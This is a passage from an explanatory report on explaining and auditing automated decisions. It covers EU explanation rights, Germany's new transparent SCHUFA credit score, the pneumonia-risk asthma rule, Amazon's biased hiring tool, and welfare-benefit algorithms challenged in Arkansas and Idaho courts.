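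As in banking, the public record omits companies that answered properly when first asked, so European law may correct more individual decisions than these disputes suggest.

### Newer rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, requires national rules to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. The right applies even if the decision is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's answer. It would not have helped CK, because paying monthly for an ordinary phone service does not count as credit.

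Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) notes that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The right could matter most where a human makes the final decision but relies on the AI system, since Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such cases.

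Clyde & Co gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Article 86 right. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date may still formally apply. But the right applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the postponed rules take effect.

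## The replacement of Germany's SCHUFA credit score

None of the European orders and fines is known to have changed a model, but SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, replaced its own in March 2026. The private company holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, and banks, phone companies and landlords rely on its assessments. It kept its old formulas secret, but consumers can calculate the new score themselves by adding up published points.

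### The 2023 ruling

SCHUFA used to argue that it only calculated how likely a person was to pay, and that the bank or shop that bought the score made the decision. If that was right, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, including the right to an explanation, applied only to those banks and shops.

In Case C-634/21, a lender had refused credit to an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise only the lender would owe applicants an explanation, and lenders generally don't know how the bureau calculated the score.

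SCHUFA needed a legal basis for the scores its customers relied on and had to give people meaningful information about how it calculated them, but the ruling did not require a simple formula. It was unclear how much information was enough until the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, and German courts are still working out the details.

### Twelve criteria and a table of points

The old scores dated from 2016. SCHUFA sold six of them, each for a different industry, and showed consumers a separate "basic score" that lenders did not use. The old method used about 250 data points according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing by the consultancy PwC's legal arm, and about 100 criteria according to mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). The two figures may refer to different things.

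The new score uses twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. It works like a US scorecard, except that SCHUFA publishes the points. The criteria include payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time spent at the current address and recent enquiries about financial products, according to Expatica, a guide for foreigners.

Payment defaults strongly affect the score. SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no default on file, 100 to someone who has just settled one, 135 a year after settlement and 152 from two years after. If a consumer forgets a phone bill, ignores the reminders and eventually pays, and the other eleven criteria are worth 500 points throughout, the score is 764 before the default, 600 just after settlement, 635 a year later and 652 from two years after settlement.

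| Payment record | Points for payment defaults | Points for the other eleven criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 264 | 500 | 764 |
| Default not yet paid | None | 500 | SCHUFA reports the default and calculates no score |
| Default just settled | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 | 500 | 635 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 | 500 | 652 |
| Entry deleted after three years | 264 | 500 | 764 |

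The consumer can see that the default lowered the score by 164 points and when those points will come back. Anyone reading the table can also see that the score recovers by only 52 points in the first two years, then jumps by 112 on the day SCHUFA deletes the entry. The consumer is hardly a much better risk that day than the day before. The jump comes from the limit on how long SCHUFA keeps the record.

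### Reasons for the change

SCHUFA had several reasons to adopt a readable score, and they are hard to separate because they overlapped in time.

| Possible cause | Timing | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | December 2023 and February 2025 | They made it much harder to keep the method secret | Neither required a simple model |
| Section 37a, the new German scoring law | First bill in 2024, in force from November 2026 | A points table makes the required disclosures easy | The law bans address data, but the score counts time at an address |
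| Public pressure | Under way by 2022 | SCHUFA began a transparency campaign before the first ruling | That campaign left the formula secret |
| Commercial motives | Old scores dated from 2016 | SCHUFA cites changes in the market | An updated score could have stayed secret |

SCHUFA explains the change by saying that people now take out more small loans and use more comparison websites than in 2016, and that they want transparency and control over their data. It does not mention the courts or the law. Huertas reports that SCHUFA has called the reform voluntary, while commentators thought the rulings had made greater transparency practically unavoidable.

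SCHUFA also had incentives that it did not list. One score is presumably cheaper to maintain than six. Consumers can see their score by opening a free SCHUFA account, and the company plans to bring its existing paid subscriptions into those accounts.

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment can't have prompted the new score. Business customers could test the score from April 2025, less than two months after the judgment, so SCHUFA must have started work on it earlier. The 2023 ruling could have prompted the project, but SCHUFA was already trying to look more open in October 2022, when it released an online simulator that showed how the main factors affected a score. Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, noted that the formula stayed secret, officially to prevent manipulation.

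With the simulator, SCHUFA offered people a limited explanation and kept its model, which suggests how it responded to public criticism when no court had ruled against it. In December 2023 the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2023), was still complaining that people could not follow the logic of their scores. SCHUFA would probably have introduced a new generation of scores anyway for commercial reasons, but the rulings and the prospect of legislation probably explain why the new scores were readable. No internal document that would confirm this is public.

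The courts might also have accepted less explanation from SCHUFA. Four people sued for a fuller account of their old scores, and on 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in their cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right to details depends on whether a company's decision rested decisively on the score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing the model, since they could affect later models too. Nearly three years after the first ruling, it was still uncertain how much SCHUFA had to explain about the scores it was abandoning.

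The case counts as a stopped model because SCHUFA is withdrawing all six industry scores, although it will not finish until the end of 2028. The withdrawal came about through complaints, press coverage and litigation. Nobody outside the company found a fault by reading the old formula. The duty to explain seems to have helped remove a model that was hard to explain, but no explanation showed that the model was bad. Someone who thinks SCHUFA acted mainly for commercial reasons would exclude the case from the count.

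### What section 37a requires

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has applied since 20 November 2026. A bill in the previous parliament contained an earlier version. The Bundestag recorded two reasons for that version: a promise in the coalition agreement to look into more transparent credit scoring, and the ruling in C-634/21.

The law gives credit bureaus the legal basis that the ruling had put in doubt, but attaches conditions. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report in which the legal committee recommended the law, contains the wording. A score may not use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, or payments into and out of their bank account. Any data it does use must demonstrably matter to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method.

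On request, a bureau must tell people:

- which of their data and which criteria it used
- the relative weight of the criteria that influenced the score most
- how informative their particular score is
- which scores it has produced and who received them

People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) confirms that the company must now disclose what most influences its score. Much of this was already public for the new score, so the law adds more for people whose lenders still use the old scores, which SCHUFA has never published in full.

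### Adoption and the remaining scores

In the summer of 2026, SCHUFA said that about 25% of companies had switched from the industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. Huertas gives the same share for March, so either few companies switched in the months after the launch or SCHUFA had not updated the figure. SCHUFA expected about 50% of companies and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of the year. The transition is long partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching.

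Applicants can recalculate the new score exactly, but until a lender switches to it, the lender decides on an old one. SCHUFA advertises that consumers and companies now see the same score, but this is true only for companies that have switched.

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA was selling other assessments besides its new score. Since the summer of 2025 it had offered lenders a mortgage score, which they requested about 300 times a week. Some large customers could also buy additional facts about a person from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new score was meant to replace only the six industry scores. According to mobiFlip's summary, vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the company because the additional assessments were harder for consumers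 to follow than the new score.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the trade press, agrees with the critics about secrecy but defends the banks' need for more data, arguing that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. The comment also says that further special models are due to follow. The mortgage score is a small exception for now, with 300 requests a week, but it affects some of the largest loans people take out. Section 37a appears to cover this score, because the law applies to any score used to decide on a contract, but not individual facts sold without a score.

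### Complaints about the new criteria

SCHUFA estimated that 83% of consumers would stay in the same score class, 9% would move up and 8% would move down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If that held for all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million would have dropped a class.

Some of them went to local consumer advice centres. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June, analyses complaints that the centres recorded between March and May. Advisers picked out particularly striking cases, so the analysis can describe problems but not show how common they are.

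Many complaints were about a score that had fallen although the person's finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts scored 695. Some complainants had asked SCHUFA for the reason and received only general information or no reply. The published points explain only the new score. To find out why it was worse than the old one, a consumer would also need the old formula, which SCHUFA has not released.

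Other people understood the criteria well enough to object to them. One complained about losing points for switching providers to save money. Another, who had never needed a credit card, thought it absurd that having an old one should earn points. A third asked what their flat had to do with their finances. These people could quote the rule they disliked, which made their complaints much more precise than a complaint about a secret number.

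A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of someone that age as risks. SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). However, a 22-year-old cannot have held a bank account or credit card for very long, so criteria that reward long-held accounts favour older people. Section 37a bans the use of age but does not mention the age of an account. The consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* considers the complaint only partly true. SCHUFA expects young people to benefit because the new score improves faster when they pay reliably.

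There is little sign that these complaints have changed the score so far:

- **Moving house.** The law's ban on address data might rule out this criterion, but the complaints did not cause the ban. The industry association Bitkom (2026) was already objecting to it in February, before the new score came out. It is unclear whether the time spent at an address counts as address data, or whether SCHUFA has dropped the criterion since the ban took effect.
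- **Switching providers.** SCHUFA had already made comparison shopping less costly when it designed the score, by treating all enquiries within 28 days as one. Closing an old account can still hurt, because data protection rules limit how long SCHUFA may count a contract that has ended. The company told consumers it was working on a solution.
- **Young people and people without credit cards.** No change is known.

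### Predictive accuracy

None of the complaints shows that a criterion is wrong. People who have just moved may default more often, even if most of them pay every bill. Only an outcome audit could settle this, and SCHUFA has the data for one. Stegmüller reports in *SCHUFA* that the company keeps historical payment records for testing the new score.

SCHUFA says that the new score predicts well and that its business customers' own tests have confirmed this, but it does not seem to have published a figure that would allow a comparison with the old scores. Huertas advises lenders to check whether the twelve criteria are enough for them or whether they need more data. Under the new score, 83% of consumers stay in the same class, which suggests that it ranks people much as the old scores did, but both could share the same mistakes.

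If the new score predicts about as well as the old one, it would be good evidence for Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, and on a far larger scale than the experiments with US credit files. Section 37a may eventually make some of the evidence public, since SCHUFA now has to tell people, on request, how informative their score is.

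## Two models their developers dropped: pneumonia risk and Amazon hiring

SCHUFA gave up its old scores under pressure from courts, lawmakers and consumers. Two of the best-known abandoned models are a pneumonia predictor from the 1990s and a recruiting tool at Amazon. As far as is known, no order or explanation requirement made their developers drop them. Only the pneumonia case is good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous fault, though both stories are told as warnings about opaque AI.

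### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research group in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Doctors on the team chose 46 facts about each patient that might help predict death, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

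The team trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. To compare them, the team took the patients each model ranked as safest, from 10% up to 60% of the total, and measured what share of them had died. Simple accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. At each level, the models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% had died.

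The models differed much more in complexity. One used nine facts and ten parameters, while the neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 parameters.

Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the records could not show how anyone would have done at home. The team openly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and it wanted a trial before doctors relied on any of the models.

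### The asthma rule

The 1997 paper lists asthma as an input and reports nothing odd about it. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program and prints two sensible rules, including one that very low blood pressure means high risk. The rule that made the project famous comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the neural network. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

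Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, as Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

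Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of patients overall. Among patients with asthma, it would kill 20% under ordinary treatment but kills only 7% in intensive care. If hospitals put all their asthma patients in intensive care, their records will include only the 7% death rate. A model trained on these records will correctly rank asthma patients as safer than average. But a hospital that uses the model to decide who can go home will send away people whose risk of death without intensive care is at least 20%.

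The doctors' explanation is plausible, but none of these papers tests it against the treatment the patients received. It may also be incomplete, judging from a study of a different illness. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people with severe sepsis, all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap, because both groups were there. If something else also protects people with asthma, sending them home with pneumonia might be less dangerous than the doctors' explanation implies.

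The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too. The team knew ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

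This counts as a stopped model, with the problem discovered by inspection. The team read a transparent model and, because of what it found, dropped a different model that it could not read.

### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression normally gives each fact one weight, so that each extra year of age changes the risk score by the same amount. An additive model gives each fact its own curve, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also allows joint effects for some pairs of facts:

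$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the patient's risk of death, β₀ is a baseline score, f_j is the curve for fact j, and f_ij is the joint effect of facts i and j. The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which separate contributions can be added. Each curve depends on a single fact, so a clinician can view it on a graph and view each joint effect as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 56 of these terms, ten of them joint effects.

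A clinician who opens the graph for asthma sees that the score for "yes" is negative, and can delete the term or redraw it. For example, an 86-year-old with asthma has a baseline score of about −2.20, and the published curve adds 0.35 for age. The asthma scores below are invented, and we assume the patient's other scores sum to zero.

| Asthma term | Asthma score | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
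|---|---|---|---|
| As learned from the data | −0.30 | −2.15 | 10.4% |
| Deleted | 0 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Redrawn by a clinician | +0.30 | −1.55 | 17.5% |

The clinician has to choose the new score, because the records don't show how asthma patients would have done without the extra care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model may not work, because the model could learn the same pattern from a related symptom, such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping such information in the data and editing the trained model.

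The graphs also revealed problems that the rule learner had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, possibly for the same reason asthma did. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The database had recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

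Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy in this comparison. The scores are on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as those for the credit models. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
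| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table does not include a neural network, but Caruana says the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

The hospital readmission model was much harder to read because it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers showed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients, rather than trying to examine the whole model. A pattern like the asthma rule could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size, even though every term is readable.

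### Amazon's recruiting tool

Nearly everything known about Amazon's tool comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The following account of how the tool worked and why it ended comes from five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously.

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build a tool that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. They trained each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

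By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Engineers edited the models to be neutral to "women's" and the other terms they had identified, but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. By early 2017 executives had lost hope in the project and Amazon had disbanded the team.

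Amazon said on the record only that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The anonymous sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. The two accounts may be compatible, depending on what Amazon meant by "evaluate".

Dastin does not report how the engineers noticed the bias. They may have looked up which terms lowered a rating, or noticed that few women were getting five stars and then searched for the reason. The case therefore can't be counted as a success for explanation. Even if the engineers did find the bias by inspecting the model, Amazon might well have dropped the tool anyway because it was unreliable.

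### Whether anyone had to read the models

Checking the pneumonia models against patient outcomes before use would not have exposed the asthma problem. The asthma patients in the test data had also received the extra care, so the models were accurate in predicting low risk for them. The error would have appeared only once doctors started sending asthma patients home, in a trial or in ordinary practice. The invented loan model that treated very high debt as safe had the same kind of fault, but the pneumonia case involved real patients.

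However, the team could have found the pattern without looking inside any model. It could have run each patient's record through the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. Doing this for every yes-or-no fact might also have revealed the chest pain problem two decades sooner. Even a table of death rates for patients with and without asthma would have given the team reason to suspect the pattern. The rule list had the advantage of showing it to people who weren't looking for it.

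The team also needed doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma. Caruana points out that the same rule would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care. It was a fault only because the team planned to use the model to change that care.

At Amazon, an outcome audit would probably have been enough to detect the bias. The engineers could have compared the ratings of men and women with similar qualifications, or submitted the same CV with and without the word "women's". Inspection would have been more useful for repairing the models, because it could show which terms to neutralise. But the engineers could not have read and judged all 50,000 terms in each of 500 models, and some of the verbs that favoured men looked harmless, so they would have needed to compare the ratings again after each repair to see whether it had worked.

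### Two cases retold many times

Both stories have changed in the retelling.

| Retelling | What it says | What the original source says |
|---|---|---|
| Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* | One hospital's policy of sending asthma patients to intensive care caused the pattern | The data came from 78 hospitals, and the doctors gave a probable explanation |
| An article by Nave for the computer company Dell | The neural network predicted that asthma lowered the risk, and was 98.5% accurate | The team read the rule in another model and inferred that the network shared it |
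| SiliconANGLE's *Amazon axes AI recruiting tool that wasn’t too keen on women* (2018) | Amazon had been using AI to sort CVs since 2014 | A team began building the tool in 2014, and Amazon denies that recruiters used it to evaluate anyone |
| People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* | The tool was rejecting women | The tool gave some women's CVs lower ratings |

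The 98.5% figure probably comes from the 1997 finding that fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk. This finding held for all eight models and did not measure their accuracy across all patients.

Caruana has also told the pneumonia story several times, with small differences. The abstract of one talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, says that the patterns had prevented complex models "from being deployed". A similar abstract from the University of Cambridge, *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare*, says that the patterns had prevented the models from going to clinical trial. Together with the 2015 paper, the 2017 talk, the Reuters report and the four retellings, that makes nine accounts of two cases. The pneumonia accounts all seem to go back to Caruana, and the Amazon accounts to Reuters. Counting each published account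 as a separate case would greatly overestimate how often this has happened.

### Rudin's argument and the case for accuracy

Rudin again argued for readable models in high-stakes decisions in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote. The paper questions whether such decisions ever require a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated to understand, and urges developers to aim for a readable model that is just as accurate. Machine learning developed largely around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where occasional mistakes matter little, but even one mistake may be too many in a high-stakes decision. According to the paper, most developers never try to build a readable model, so they can't know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

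The pneumonia case fits this argument well because the additive model was as accurate as the black boxes, and a clinician could correct a fault in it that test results would not have revealed.

The main reply is that accuracy also saves lives and money, so a hospital that insists on a readable model may harm patients by using a less accurate one. Much of the Pittsburgh group, including Caruana, had made this case long before Rudin's paper. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues studied 2,287 patients, this time including some treated at home, and predicted severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Their best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. They estimated that following the network's advice would have reduced the share of patients admitted to hospital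 from 59% to 43%, saving about $1.5 billion a year across US emergency departments. They concluded that even a small gain in accuracy was worth pursuing.

The team's own results weaken this reply. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851 and a simple model that weighed each finding separately scored 0.854, neither significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression had scored about 0.83 when trained on fewer patients, so its low final score may be due to how the team selected its variables. The team also estimated the savings by assuming that patients would do as well at home as they had in hospital. Of the 394 test patients the network would have sent home, 132 had been treated in hospital. The asthma rule is a good reason to doubt that all 132 would have been safe at home.

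The team may have considered the 1990s network too risky for patients, but it had not given up on neural networks. In the 2005 study, the team recommended further studies to test whether such models would work in practice.

The argument for accuracy is stronger when the inputs mean little by themselves. A doctor can understand a curve for age or asthma, but would learn nothing from a curve for a single pixel of a chest X-ray. An additive model of this kind would therefore be little help to someone building software to read scans, and they may have to choose between a less accurate readable model and a neural network.

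## Welfare algorithms examined in court in Arkansas, Idaho and the Netherlands

Unlike the Pittsburgh researchers, who could read their pneumonia rules, people whose benefits depend on a government formula usually can't see how it works. In Arkansas and Idaho, disabled people had to sue to find out how the state had calculated their care, and their lawyers and experts then found serious faults. In the Netherlands, the government kept its fraud-detection model secret throughout the court case and had to stop using it partly for that reason.

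### Care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for some disabled people to have help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead, in a programme that served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

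The algorithm sorted people into a fixed set of Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, each with its own number of hours. An assessor filled in a long questionnaire about the person's health and abilities, and software used the answers to choose the group. The Verge reported in 2018 that about 60 of the answers affected the result. If one group received 32 hours a week and the next 46, for example, a person near the boundary could lose 14 hours because an assessor ticked one box differently. A nurse could no longer use their own judgement to restore those hours.

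People receiving care noticed the harm first. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours of care had fallen.

Legal Aid of Arkansas first contested individual cuts. A hearing officer reversed the cut for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court. They said the algorithm had reduced their hours by 43% on average, and the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

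The Verge reported that the litigation also revealed two coding mistakes. The software did not account properly for diabetes, and it mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These seem to have been mistakes in coding the method, not in the method itself.

On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it. The department acknowledges on its website that the reason was its public notice, which had not described the nature and significance of the change in how it assessed people. The coding mistakes did not decide the case, however, since the same reason would have applied to software without them.

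The department adopted an emergency rule within days and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two in April 2019, because the emergency rule had satisfied the order. Returning the decisions to nurses would also have been difficult. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency had told Arkansas it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

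The state abandoned the algorithm about three years after introducing it. Johnson and colleagues credit the people affected, their lawyers and the press as well as the court. The case counts as a stopped model whose problems came to light through both litigation and inspection. But inspection probably contributed less to the outcome than the missing notice did.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho sets a yearly limit on what Medicaid will spend on home and community care for each adult with a developmental disability. An assessor records the person's needs on a form, and a spreadsheet converts the answers into dollars:

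$$\text{budget}=c+\sum_j w_j$$

Here c is a starting amount that the state calls the constant, and w_j is the positive or negative amount attached to the answer in field j. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gives part of the calculation for a participant called K.C.

| Field | Adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
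| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Further fields raised or lowered the total to produce K.C.'s final budget. A state employee had chosen the dollar amounts using statistical software that predicted future spending from past spending and assessment results. The formula therefore estimated what people with similar answers would spend, which may differ from what they need.

In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare changed the constant, the variables and their weights in its budget formula. Many budgets fell sharply. The budget of a man called Matthew S. in the court papers fell 35%, from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced.

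Matthew and others went to Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, who later described the case to the US Senate. Eppink asked the department how it turned assessments into budgets, and its lawyers replied that this was a "trade secret", according to Eppink (2023), in *AI in Government*. Thirteen people sued in January 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the department to disclose its method, which was a handful of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

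### Faults in the data behind the formula

The formulas alone did not explain the cuts, since no one can tell from a dollar amount for age alone whether it is correct. Eppink's team questioned officials under oath, and each named someone else who could supposedly explain the results. The team then hired a statistician, a specialist in how Medicaid allocates money and an expert on developmental disability. Gathering the data and documents they needed took months.

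The department had started with the records of 3,512 participants and lost most of them along the way.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original data from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly erroneous records | about 2,200 |
| After removing records whose Medicaid number matched nothing | about 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

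The department built the formula from about 21% of its original records. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently without counting the records discarded at the first stage. One record listed a budget of $24 million. At the time, the department did not find out why the software had rejected the last 265 records. A later analysis showed that those records lacked crucial assessment data.

The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. A sample that size can be enough if the missing records resemble the rest, but these did not. The department's own analyst found that the region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because it had changed how it kept its records. The court also inferred from the number of known errors that there were others nobody had found. The department had also written one of the two assessment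 questionnaires itself and never validated it.

Other evidence against the formula came from its results. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them. When the department still let staff reconsider disputed budgets, staff raised 62% of them. That figure covers only reviewed budgets, so it doesn't show how many budgets were too low overall. But anyone with access to the reviews could have calculated it without seeing the spreadsheet. The department had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, though it knew it should. The manager said lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit.

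In March 2016 the court ruled that the formula violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. The court ordered the department to plan improvements to the formula and test it regularly.

Inspecting the formula mattered to this ruling, because the faults it revealed gave the court grounds to order a better one. When the department objected to paying for the plaintiffs' investigation of the formula, the judge replied that understanding it had been "crucial to the prevailing arguments". But the court had stopped the budget cuts years earlier because the notices didn't tell people why their budgets had fallen, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. When the court extended this protection to everyone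 in the programme in 2014, it restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, a statement by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants.

### Costs and delays

Eppink's team spent over $40,000 on experts, and its lawyers and paralegals put in more than 2,000 hours to win the case and secure a settlement. In 2016 the court awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years. The experts cost about $10 for each of the roughly 4,000 people affected, but few people on Medicaid could pay $40,000 to dispute their own budget. Eppink said the clients were lucky to have found a lawyer with time to take the case.

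The settlement, which the court approved in January 2017, required a new formula, ideally within two years. The department chose a new assessment questionnaire after consulting a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2021 those lawyers asked to see the manual assessors had to follow. The publisher refused to let participants have it, although it sold the manual on its website for $130. A judge wrote that withholding it from them throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, and the publisher stopped working with the state.

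Early data had suggested that the replacement might also set some budgets too low. In one group, it would have met the needs of 23% of people only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all". Those figures come from Eppink, who was arguing against the system. Without the same figures for the old formula, we can't tell whether it or the replacement was worse.

The old formula was still in use in March 2025, when the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt for missing its deadline. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the court still acknowledged that the department had made serious efforts. The judge, who had presided over the case for 13 years, added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole departments. In January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option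 Overview* (2026) described the department as "back to square one".

The delay has also contributed to a pay cut for the people who provide care. Idaho raised their pay rates in 2022, partly to support the new system. In 2026 legislators took back some of the increase, and some argued that the system it was meant for had never arrived, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

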